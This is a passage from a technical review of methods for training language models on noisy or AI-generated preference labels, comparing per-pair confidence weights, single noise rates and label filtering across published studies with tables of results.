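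Small batches make the rule less reliable. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used batches of 16 and reduced w to 0.2 because they were concerned that the confidence loss would introduce randomness and instability within a single batch. The loss then improved accuracy only slightly. They also changed the models, the data and the mixing weight, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to batch size alone.

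### Batch size

The standard deviation of a batch average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by √n, where n is the number of independent examples, so halving it requires four times as many examples. The middle column below assumes that individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column shows how often the half-and-half rule would give the wrong hardened prediction in a balanced dataset, even if the student ranked every "yes" example above every "no" example.

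| Examples in batch | Standard deviation of average confidence | Wrong hardened predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.071 | 14% |
| 16 | 0.050 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.035 | 7% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 128 | 0.018 | 4% |

The number of examples in an average can be smaller than the nominal batch size. To save memory, training code often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Lee and colleagues object that β-DPO's statistics depend on the size of these micro-batches. Ecosyste.ms' *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View* reproduces instructions for the β-DPO code, and its example command splits 64 pairs over four GPUs and two accumulation steps, leaving eight pairs in each micro-batch. If the code averages each micro-batch separately, the noise in each average is 2.8 times as large as for all 64 pairs, and the same settings can behave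 differently on different hardware.

Sharing the gaps between GPUs would help, but the accumulation steps run one after another, so a full-batch average would require computing all the gaps before the first gradient. A running average takes less computation. With 90% of the weight on the old value, it is as noisy as a simple average over 19 batches, as long as the true average stays constant.

Similar examples reduce the benefit of a large batch. Suppose 64 pairs come from eight prompts, with eight pairs each, and confidences for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is only as precise as one from

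64 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 14 independent pairs

### Sorted and unbalanced batches

Random batches from the same dataset all have the same expected average at a given point in training. Differences between their averages are only sampling noise, so a running average or a global value updated during training would be more accurate. Per-batch values can capture real differences only if the batches differ systematically, for instance because the training code groups examples by source or length.

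Suppose one source of preference pairs has an average reward gap of 1 and another has an average of 3. If batches alternate between the sources, M₀ stays close to 2, and β-DPO with α = 0.6 uses a β of about 0.04 for the low-gap batches and 0.16 for the high-gap ones. If every batch contains equal numbers from both, all the pairs get about 0.1. If a batch has 56 high-gap pairs and eight low-gap pairs, its average gap is 2.75 and all 64 pairs get a β of about 0.145, compared with the 0.04 that the eight low-gap pairs would get in a batch of their own.

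Long runs of batches from one source cause a different problem. After many high-gap batches, M₀ approaches 3 and β returns to 0.1, so the method no longer treats those pairs differently. When the first low-gap batch arrives, M₀ falls only to 2.8, which gives

β = 0.1 × [1 + 0.6 × (1 − 2.8)] = −0.008

The formula would reverse every label in that batch. Ten batches after the switch, β would be about 0.06 and still rising towards 0.1. Sorting by class is even worse for the half-and-half rule, because if every correct answer in a batch is "yes", half the hardened predictions are wrong. When the source of each label is known, keeping a separate running average for each source avoids the dependence on batch order and can still follow changes during training.

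## Do per-pair weights beat a single noise rate for AI preference labels?

When a separate model judges preference pairs, its output probabilities can serve as confidence scores for its labels. People have also labeled many of the same pairs, so researchers can check these probabilities against the human labels or replace them with a single measured error rate.

### Probabilities from an AI judge

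Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI project asked a language model which of two replies better followed a written principle. The researchers scaled the model's probabilities for the two options to add up to 1 and used them as soft targets, which worked better than hard labels and were fairly well calibrated. But when the model reasoned step by step first, its reasoning usually named a winner, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

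Clamping turns confidences of 0.98 and 0.75 into the same target, 0.6. If almost every value lies outside the clamping range, almost every pair gets that target, and the method is close to global label smoothing.

Harrison Lee and others at Google also used soft targets in a 2023 study of RLAIF. They ran the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averaged the results to reduce its position bias. If a summary gets 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, its target is 0.7. Their best setup agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs.

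A judge's probabilities can rank pairs well and still be poor targets. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) lists judge confidence and human agreement for four levels of pair difficulty.

| Judge's confidence | Human agreement | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.72 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 0.78 | 25% |
| 0.79 | 0.84 | 25% |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 10% |

If we treat human agreement as the probability that a label is correct, giving every label the average of 0.79 has a squared error of 0.0036. Using the judge's own confidence has an error of 0.0067, almost twice as large, because the judge is underconfident at every level. Adding 0.08 to each confidence cuts the error to 0.001. The per-pair confidences beat the average here only after calibration against human labels.

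### One rate for every pair

Conservative DPO and robust DPO assume every label has the same probability ε of being flipped. Conservative DPO gives every pair a soft target of 1 − ε. Robust DPO uses the unbiased loss from noisy-label learning, which is equivalent to a soft target of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose every reader prefers response A on a group of similar pairs, and 20% of the labels are flipped. The table gives the average target for A, which is the value p converges to if the model treats the pairs alike.

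| Assumed flip rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 2.00 |

Conservative DPO moves further from the correct answer as the assumed noise rate rises, even when that rate is right. It limits overconfidence but doesn't correct for flipped labels. Robust DPO recovers the correct answer when the assumed rate is right and partly corrects for the noise when it is too low. If the rate is too high, the target probability exceeds 1, and training keeps pushing the margin up however large it becomes. On pairs where readers split 70–30, an assumed rate of 30% would teach the model a split of 80–20.

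Assuming the wrong noise rate doesn't change which response the model prefers, as long as the true and assumed rates are both below 50%. But no single rate can correct a judge that is usually wrong about a particular kind of pair, such as one that always prefers the longer answer to a simple question.

### Per-pair confidence that ignores the label

Some per-pair methods estimate how clear-cut a comparison is, without asking whether its label is right. Confidence-aware label smoothing, the method of Huang and colleagues, softens labels more where people are more divided. Let c be the share of people who prefer one response, and let the label be one person's choice. If a method knows how divided people are but not which side they favor, the target for the labeled response with the smallest expected squared error is

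0.5 + (2c − 1)² / 2

This gives 0.82 when people split 90–10 and 0.58 when they split 70–30. If half the pairs split 95–5 and half split 60–40, the average squared error is 0.024 with separate targets, 0.061 with the best shared target (0.71), and 0.144 with hard labels. So the potential gain is large if the method can estimate the splits accurately.

Margin matching, proposed in 2024, sets the confidence for each pair using quality scores, such as grades from a stronger model. It converts the gap between the two responses' scores into a soft target, using the same curve that DPO uses to convert a margin into a probability. If a one-point gap gives a target of 0.73, a four-point gap gives 0.98, whereas a single "better" label would treat both pairs the same.

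Noise-robust DPO (nrDPO), from 2025, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight with three parts. The weight is higher if a frozen reference model clearly favors one of the responses, if that preference survives when most of the prompt is removed, and if the responses have similar lengths.

TUR-DPO looks at the reasoning in each response. It breaks a response into claims, links them in a small graph, and repeats the extraction three times with slight variations. Its uncertainty score u is higher if the graphs differ or if a separate model is unsure whether the claims are correct. The weight is

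w = 1.2 / (1 + average u of the two responses)

with a minimum of 0.05 and a maximum of 1. An average uncertainty of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.8, and 2 gives 0.4.

The weights in TUR-DPO and the basic version of nrDPO stay the same when a pair's label is reversed, so they can reduce the influence of ambiguous pairs but can't distinguish a flipped label from a correct one. They also can't change where p settles for a group of similar pairs, because they reduce the influence of correct and flipped labels together.

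### Per-pair confidence that checks the label

To correct flipped labels, a multiplier must depend on which response the label favors. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derived the ratio it needs. If 90% of readers prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of labels favor A. The labels for A then need a weight

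(0.90/0.10) / (0.74/0.26) = 3.2

times as large as the labels for B.

This ratio is unknown in practice, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights. The network takes two scores from the model being trained, the DPO margin and the sum of the two terms whose difference is the margin. At the start, each weight equals p, the model's probability for the labeled preference, so the push on a pair is p(1 − p). If the model strongly disagrees with a label, with p = 0.1, the push is 0.09, compared with 0.9 in plain DPO.

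The network learns without clean labels. Qu and colleagues translate a prompt into Chinese and back, leaving the two responses unchanged. If the model confidently preferred one response under the original prompt, they adjust the network so that a weighted training step makes the model more likely to keep that preference under the back-translated prompt.

This rewards consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. On dialogue data, a model trained on clean labels kept its preference in 97% of confident cases, but only 76% of those preferences matched the human labels.

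The stricter version of nrDPO also checks labels by dropping any pair in which the reference model ranks the response labeled worse above the one labeled better.

### RE-PO combines the two levels

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, learn one reliability r for each annotator and use it to calculate a confidence for every label:

C = r × p / [r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)]

Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.9, and p is the probability the model gives to the annotator's label. The label gets a confidence of 0.9 if the model has no preference (p is 0.5), 0.5 if p is 0.1, and 0.16 if p is 0.02. This confidence then becomes a soft target. After each batch, the annotator's reliability moves 10% of the way towards the average confidence of their labels in that batch.

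With r held fixed, this gives the same gradient as forward correction with a noise rate of 1 − r. RE-PO adds a way to learn the rate. Cao and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. If those probabilities are wrong, a reliable annotator who disagrees with the model can look unreliable.

In the DPO version of RE-PO, a very low confidence weakens the push toward the label but doesn't reverse it as long as r exceeds 0.5, so Cao and colleagues' statement that it reverses the direction of training isn't quite right. The push is C − p, and C stays above p for any such r. At p = 0.02, the push is still 0.14 toward the label, compared with 0.98 under plain DPO. RE-PO therefore gives such a label little weight without training the model toward its opposite, which makes it safer than CREAM's individual scores.

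The confidences can identify real labeling mistakes. In one pair, the prompt asked for the number of a topic category and nothing else. Both responses began with the correct number, but the one labeled as preferred went on to invent and answer several more questions, some wrongly. RE-PO gave that label a confidence of 0.037.

When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, RE-PO estimates one reliability for all the labels. With several AI judges, it could estimate a reliability for each, but errors the judges share would still skew its estimates.

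### Random flips

Qu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between per-pair weights and a known global rate. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in two human-labeled datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of dialogues, and trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models for one pass. Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses with those from plain DPO on 800 prompts. The table gives 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a value above 1 means the model won more often than it lost against plain DPO.

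| Score against plain DPO | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, true rate | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Robust DPO, true rate | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr.DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Weight fixed at p | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| Learned weight | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

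Per-pair weights did better than robust DPO's single noise rate at 20% and 30% noise, even though robust DPO had information that is rarely available in practice. At 40% noise, robust DPO beat both fixed weighting rules on summaries, and all the per-pair methods scored within 0.02 of it on dialogues. Sampling error alone is about 0.025 for each score, and each result comes from one training run.

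Dr.DPO, which shares several authors with β-DPO, weights pairs in proportion to p within each batch at the setting used here, so it should behave much like the method in the row below it. The two rows agree closely on summaries but differ by up to 0.05 on dialogues, which gives a further idea of the noise in these results.

The learned weights became less informative as noise increased. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could barely separate them.

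The learned method's results also depend on how confident a preference must be before it can be used to train the network. Qu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6. Raising it to 0.7 lowered the scores on summaries to 1.34 at 20% noise and 1.41 at 40%, about the same as robust DPO, but the score at 30% noise stayed at 1.52.

Conservative DPO might have done better with a smaller smoothing value, but Qu and colleagues set it to the flip rate instead of tuning it. With 40% flips, that makes the average target on a clear pair only 0.52, which corresponds to a margin of 0.08. Plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.41, so conservative DPO hardly trains the model in this case. Its poor results therefore don't mean that all global smoothing is harmful.

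TUR-DPO was also more robust than plain DPO to random label flips. The test used school mathematics problems, and an AI judge assigned the preference labels before the flips.

| Labels flipped | DPO score (%) | TUR-DPO score (%) | DPO, share of clean score kept | TUR-DPO, share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 | 96% | 97% |
| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 | 81% | 89% |
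| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 | 72% | 82% |

The weights probably don't explain this, since they can't detect a flip. TUR-DPO also adds a reward for well-supported reasoning to the DPO margin. With no added flips, the full method scored 62.8%. It scored 60.3% without the weights and 58.9% without the reward, which is almost the same as plain DPO.

The reward itself doesn't explain the robustness either. If it scores the response labeled better one point above the other, the initial push is 0.27. If the label is flipped, the response now labeled better scores one point below the other, and the push rises to 0.73. Taken literally, the formula trains harder on a flipped label than on a correct one.

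Abas and colleagues recommend randomizing the weights as a check on such methods. Shuffling the weights between pairs would keep their overall distribution but remove any information about individual pairs. A baseline with a single flip rate would be just as useful, but the noise test compares TUR-DPO only with plain DPO.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Random flips are a convenient test, but an AI judge is more likely to err when two responses are close in quality. A 2025 theoretical study by Shawn Im and Sharon Li analyzes both patterns for models that train for a limited number of steps. In the second pattern,

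chance of a flip = 1 / (1 + e^(α × quality gap))

With α = 0.5, the chance is 38% for a quality gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 4.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, used these two patterns to study when reducing some weights brings the average gradient closer to the one from correct labels. With random flips, their condition for an improvement is

flip rate > average of (1 − p) over correctly labeled pairs

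At the start of training p is 0.5, so the condition fails for any flip rate below 50%, and down-weighting removes more useful signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the model orders most pairs correctly. If the flip rate depends on the quality gap, the condition holds when the labeler is less certain than the model. This is a sufficient condition, so weighting may also help when it fails.

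The paper's own method, PORT, weights each position in the two responses rather than the pair as a whole. It ranks the probabilities of all the words and word fragments in a batch, then gives less weight to positions where the rejected response ranks higher than the preferred one.

They compared it with methods at several levels on the harmlessness part of the dialogue data. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training.

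| Win rate (%) | Random flips, 20% | Random flips, 30% | Random flips, 40% | Flips that depend on the quality gap, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 59.3 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Conservative DPO (one rate) | 63.4 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| Robust DPO (one rate) | 64.2 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 55.3 |
| β-DPO (per batch) | 66.7 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Dr.DPO (per pair) | 65.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 58.5 |
| Filtered DPO (drops pairs) | 64.2 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 56.1 |
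| SamS (selects pairs in each batch) | 65.9 | 65.8 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| PORT (per position) | 68.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 62.5 |

At 40% noise, Dr.DPO's lead over robust DPO was about the same with random flips (3.4 points) as with flips that depended on the quality gap (3.2 points), even though per-pair weights should have a larger advantage when the chance of an error varies between pairs. Gap-dependent flips made every robust method about 3 points worse than random flips did, and didn't favor the methods with finer-grained weights.

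These gaps are uncertain because the evaluation used only 100 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 5 points. Using the same prompts for every method makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. Zhu and colleagues don't state which flip rates they gave conservative and robust DPO, so those baselines may be weak.

They also compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of simulated human feedback, with 30% of labels flipped, over three training runs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, robust DPO had a win rate of 62.1% and Dr.DPO had 61.6%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, robust DPO had 50.4% and Dr.DPO had 52.5%. Win rates typically varied by about 1 point between runs, so neither method had a consistent advantage.

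PORT's lead may not come entirely from its finer weights. It multiplies all of them by 1.5, which has much the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.15. The other methods kept β at 0.1.

Filtering pairs roughly matched or slightly beat regularizing the loss with conservative DPO. SamS was ahead by 2.5 points at 20% noise and 4 points at 30%. A 2024 study by Yang Gao and others found that confidence-based filtering helped substantially with some types of noise. It also found that a 10-point increase in the noise rate could lower win rates by up to 30 points, so even a moderately better estimate of which labels to drop could matter.

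### Real AI labels

The nrDPO researchers replaced human labels on harmlessness data with labels from two Llama-3.1 models. On 5,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model reversed 53.3% of the human preferences and the 70-billion-parameter model reversed 53.9%, so both agreed with people slightly less often than chance. Each model's labels came from comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two responses. A model can assign a harmful reply a high probability without judging it better, so the result may not apply to models that are asked directly which response is better.

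The table gives the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter student on human-labeled test pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | Human labels | Human labels, 30% flipped | AI labels, 8B teacher | AI labels, 70B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 64.8 | 58.5 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| nrDPO | 65.5 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| nrDPO with gate | 60.8 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 57.2 |

The weights alone made little difference with either flipped or AI labels, as one would expect from weights that ignore the label's direction. The gate added about 10 points with AI labels but subtracted 4 with clean human ones.

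With the gate, accuracy stayed between 57% and 62% whatever the source of the labels, which suggests that the reference model had more influence than the labels. The gate keeps only pairs on which the reference model and the label agree. Its effect can be estimated by assuming that the reference model is right on 56% of pairs, about the accuracy of the fine-tuned models in the study, and that its errors are independent of the label errors. The gate would then raise label accuracy from 70% to 75% with 30% random flips, but only from 47% to 53% with labels from the 8-billion-parameter teacher.

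A single rate would help little with the AI labels. At a flip rate of 53.3%, the divisor 1 − 2ε in robust DPO is −0.066, so the method would reverse every label and magnify the errors about 15 times. The study compared nrDPO with plain DPO but not with conservative or robust DPO, even on the randomly flipped labels, where a single rate is a natural choice.

Cao and colleagues included single-rate methods in experiments on machine-generated labels with no added noise, where separate reward models had ranked the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for RE-PO and label smoothing, each combined with four preference losses. IPO and CPO are variants of DPO with different losses.

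| Win rate (%): standard / smoothed / RE-PO | Mistral, 7B | Llama-3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 / 29.7 / 35.5 | 40.8 / 41.3 / 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 / 29.7 / 32.9 | 43.6 / 40.3 / 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 / 26.5 / 30.4 | 44.5 / 48.1 / 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 / 28.5 / 27.6 | 35.9 / 35.3 / 40.1 |

RE-PO did best in six of the eight comparisons and label smoothing in the other two. Robust DPO scored 28.1% on Mistral and 37.3% on Llama-3, below plain DPO on both. These comparisons are the best evidence here that per-pair confidence helps with real machine-generated labels.

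The size of the advantage depends on tuning. The 35.5% for DPO on Mistral came from the best of eight settings of starting reliability and update speed that Cao and colleagues tried. The other seven scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, all above label smoothing's 29.7% but mostly by less than 2 points. In theory, the starting reliability shouldn't matter in the long run, yet changing it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the score by 4.6 points. They report no similar search for the best smoothing value or flip rate.

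Another RE-PO experiment used preferences from 227 human annotators and learned a reliability for each. Compared with plain DPO, RE-PO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3 and from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral. Plain DPO was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning a separate reliability for each annotator works better than learning one for all of them.

None of these studies compares per-pair weights with a carefully tuned single rate on real AI labels. Adding that comparison would take little extra work. Abas and colleagues had people check 200 examples in each domain to calibrate their judge, which is enough to estimate a 20% error rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

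## When does keeping only a weak teacher's trusted labels help?

A strong model trained on a weak teacher's labels often becomes more accurate than the teacher, but it copies some of the teacher's mistakes. Training it only on the labels most likely to be right leaves fewer mistakes to copy, but also fewer examples, and usually easier ones.

### How much cleaner the labels must be

Suppose a weak teacher labels 1,000 similar preference pairs, is right 65% of the time and makes independent errors. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 300 on average, which is ten times the standard deviation of 30. A filter that keeps 300 labels matches that ratio only if 75% of them are right, and one that keeps 100 needs 85%. Below these accuracies, filtering loses more information by discarding labels than it gains by keeping a more accurate set.

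Errors that follow a pattern don't average out, so a filter that removes them can help even if it also discards many good labels.

### Counting repeated answers

An early method estimated reliability by asking the teacher each question in several ways. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword mathematics problems. They then used the answer counts in two ways. A filter kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are. A weighting rule kept every question but gave each distinct answer a weight proportional to

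e^(share of answers / 0.2)

If three of five answers are "10%" and two are "5%", the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With a 4–1 split, they are 0.95 and 0.05.

The table averages the results over four pairs of teacher and student, with the same number of training examples for each method.

| Accuracy (%) | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.4 | 44.8 | 81.6 | 7.3 |
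| Student, all questions | 82.7 | 49.7 | 67.0 | 7.1 |
| Student, entropy filter | 84.1 | 50.5 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| Student, answer weights | 82.4 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 7.7 |
| Student, true labels | 88.5 | 58.0 | 86.8 | 11.3 |

The filter did better on HellaSwag (common sense) and ETHICS (moral judgments), and the weights did better on MMLU (general knowledge). The largest gain, nearly 15 points on ETHICS, only brought the students back to their teachers' accuracy. Neither method was best overall. Results also varied between model pairs, and the filter lowered HellaSwag accuracy for one of the four.

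### Confidence-weighted preference optimization

Afzali and colleagues measured a teacher's confidence from a single pass instead of asking it repeatedly. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), gives a small language model a new last layer that assigns each response one score. The model trains on human preferences for 30% of the pairs, then labels the rest. The difference between a pair's two scores gives C, the teacher's confidence in its choice, and the pair's multiplier is 2C − 1. These small teachers agreed with human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs.

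Before using weights, Afzali and colleagues tried keeping only the most confident labels. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the student's response above the one the same model gave before preference training. The table shows averages over three versions of Anthropic's dialogue data: harmlessness, helpfulness and both together.

| Reward-model score (%) | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All weak labels | Human labels |
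|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B student | 70.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B student | 66.9 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 60.4 |

Training on the most confident 30% of weak labels beat training on human labels for the whole set by 4.4 and 6.4 points. Weighting every pair did better, with averages of 71.8% and 72.7%. It also avoids the need to choose a cutoff, which is useful because the best cutoff differed between datasets. Changing the weight from 2C − 1 to C, which never falls below 0.5, lowered the Qwen average from 72.7% to 69.4%.

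However, each result comes from one training run, and the baselines differ between tables. On the combined dialogue data, the OPT student trained on human labels scored 64.4% in the selection experiment but 71.5% in a later comparison, and the Qwen student scored 61.8% and 71.1%. Training on the top 30% of weak labels scored 67.7% for OPT and 71.3% for Qwen, so against the higher baselines it is clearly worse for OPT and roughly equal for Qwen. The 7- and 9-point differences between baselines are also larger than weighting's 2- to 4-point lead over filtering on this data. If the two experiments used different settings, that lead may not come from the weights.

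Another problem with the main comparison is that better labels could account for some or all of CW-PO's lead over unweighted labels. CW-PO led by 3.4 points, averaged over three preference losses and two large students, but the unweighted labels came from teachers that were trained differently and agreed with people on about 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for the CW-PO teachers.

Scoring with a reward model may also favor CW-PO, because its teacher is itself a small reward model and may share the scorer's biases, such as a bias toward longer replies. Weighting still helped when GPT-4 was the judge, which eases this concern. With the DPO loss, it raised the average win rate from 54.0% to 56.3% for a 13-billion-parameter OPT student and from 80.7% to 83.1% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student.

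Per-pair weights can also work alongside a global noise rate. Afzali and colleagues combined theirs with robust DPO at a fixed flip rate of 10%. Compared with weighted DPO, the average reward-model score rose from 60.3% to 62.7% for the OPT student and from 75.6% to 77.3% for the Qwen student.

The method worked poorly when the student kept generating new responses for the teacher to judge. On dialogues, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 55.1% with confidence weights and 56.3% without them, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model supplied the labels. The small teacher had trained only on a fixed set of responses, and its confidence was not very useful for weighting unfamiliar ones.

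### Wrong labels or close calls?

A filter might help by removing wrong labels or by removing pairs of nearly equal quality. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, ran a test that helps separate these explanations. Their 125-million-parameter teacher agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs. Training a student on only those pairs gave an average reward of 4.78, slightly below the 4.84 from training on all the teacher's labels. Training on only the pairs where the teacher disagreed with people still raised the reward from about 2.2 to 4.01.

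If human labels were always correct, the filter in this test would have been perfect, and the earlier arithmetic would predict a large gain. But when the teacher and people disagreed, the reward model gave the teacher's choice the higher reward 44% of the time. The two responses' rewards also differed by an average of only 0.36 in those pairs, compared with 2.27 where the teacher and people agreed. So the most confident 30% of labels may help mainly because the responses in those pairs differ clearly.

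*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that difficult preference pairs lowered performance, and that reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't prevent the drop. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped.

### Trust functions

The effect of selection is easier to see on questions with known answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct. The network's input is the teacher's last-layer hidden state, the list of numbers the teacher computes just before producing its output. The network learns from questions with known answers, where each teacher answer can be marked right or wrong. It then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones.

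For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU and then used to score answers to five other multiple-choice datasets. The table gives average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 student with a 1-billion-parameter teacher, and for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher.

| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2, accuracy (%) | Qwen3, accuracy (%) |
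|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.1 | 77.3 |
| At random | 69.3 | 83.8 |
| Teacher's confidence | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| Teacher's confidence, with five solved examples in the prompt | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| Agreement between two teachers | 70.9 | 82.9 |
| Reward model | 68.8 | 82.6 |
| Trust function | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| True labels | 73.8 | 85.2 |

Every trained student saw the same number of examples, and every selected label counted equally, so the weak-label rows differ only in the score used to select the labels. A per-example score is useful only if it predicts which labels are right. For both students, ranking labels by the teacher's confidence was no better than picking them at random.

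Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed true labels to set the budget, because it equaled the number of questions the teacher had answered correctly, up to 2,000. The trust function was also trained on about 100,000 labeled questions, which gave it much more information than the competing methods had. A fairer comparison would have included a student trained directly on those questions.

About 60% of the trust function's lead over the teacher's confidence for the OLMo2 student comes from one dataset, OpenBookQA, where accuracy rose from 54.6% to 68.6%. The trust function separated the teacher's right answers from its wrong ones perfectly on OpenBookQA, almost perfectly on the two ARC science datasets, and much less well on SciQ and SocialIQA.

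Perfect separation is surprising for a teacher that answers only a third of OpenBookQA's test questions correctly, and overlapping data could explain it. MMLU has about 16,000 questions of its own and comes with roughly 100,000 auxiliary training questions from other sources, including ARC and OpenBookQA. The size of the trust function's training set suggests that it included these. If so, the trust function had probably been trained on the true answers to many of the questions it later scored.

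The comparison on SciQ and SocialIQA is safer. Averaged over both datasets and all eight students, the trust function beat the teacher's plain confidence by 1.0 point, but it beat the teacher's confidence with five solved examples in the prompt by only 0.2 points.

### Mathematics and chess

For mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers came from the teacher. The first two columns below show results on AIME, a hard competition, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. The last column shows results on MATH for a Llama student with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher.

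| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3 4B, AIME | Qwen3 8B, AIME | Llama-3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.9 | 18.9 | 45.8 |
| Random selection | 19.6 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Teacher's confidence | 20.7 | 25.6 | 41.3 |
| Trust function | 22.0 | 26.6 | 51.1 |
| True labels | 22.9 | 27.4 | 51.7 |

On AIME, random selection already achieved 73% and 84% of the improvement from true labels, leaving little for a better score to add. The Llama student got worse when trained on random or confident labels, and improved only with labels chosen by the trust function. That function had learned from GSM8K, a different set of problems, so this is the strongest evidence that selecting weak labels with a better score can make them help the student instead of harming it.

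In chess, a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher that solved 6.9% of test puzzles proposed the moves used as labels. The trust function selected easier puzzles than random selection did. To check whether this explained its advantage, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also drew a random set with the same mix of difficulties as the trusted set, and labeled the trusted puzzles with the correct moves.

| Puzzles solved (%), by student size | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
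|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Teacher's confidence | 23.0 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| Trust function | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted puzzles with true moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Unfiltered puzzles with true moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain over random selection but none of the gain for the two largest. The 14-billion-parameter student did 3.7 points better when trained on true moves for the trusted puzzles than on true moves for unfiltered ones, so part of the benefit comes from which puzzles the student sees, whatever their labels.

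### New tasks and new cutoffs

A trust function doesn't carry over to a different kind of task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how often a trust function scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. A function trained on MMLU did so 92% of the time on the other multiple-choice datasets, though overlapping questions may inflate that figure. One trained on chess did so 56% of the time on the same datasets.

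So a user with a new task needs some labeled examples of the same type. In chess, the figure was 76% with 100 labeled puzzles, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000.

Labeled examples can also set the cutoff. If n of them score above a proposed cutoff, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above it is at most

observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

With 474 labels above the cutoff and δ = 0.1, the second term is 4.9 percentage points, so an error limit of 10% requires an observed error rate of about 5%. Using 3,000 labeled puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a cutoff that kept 16% of the remaining puzzles, with an error rate below 10%. The guarantee applies only to a cutoff chosen in advance. After they corrected for trying 3,000 cutoffs, the lowest error limit they could prove was about 15%.

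### What filtering removes

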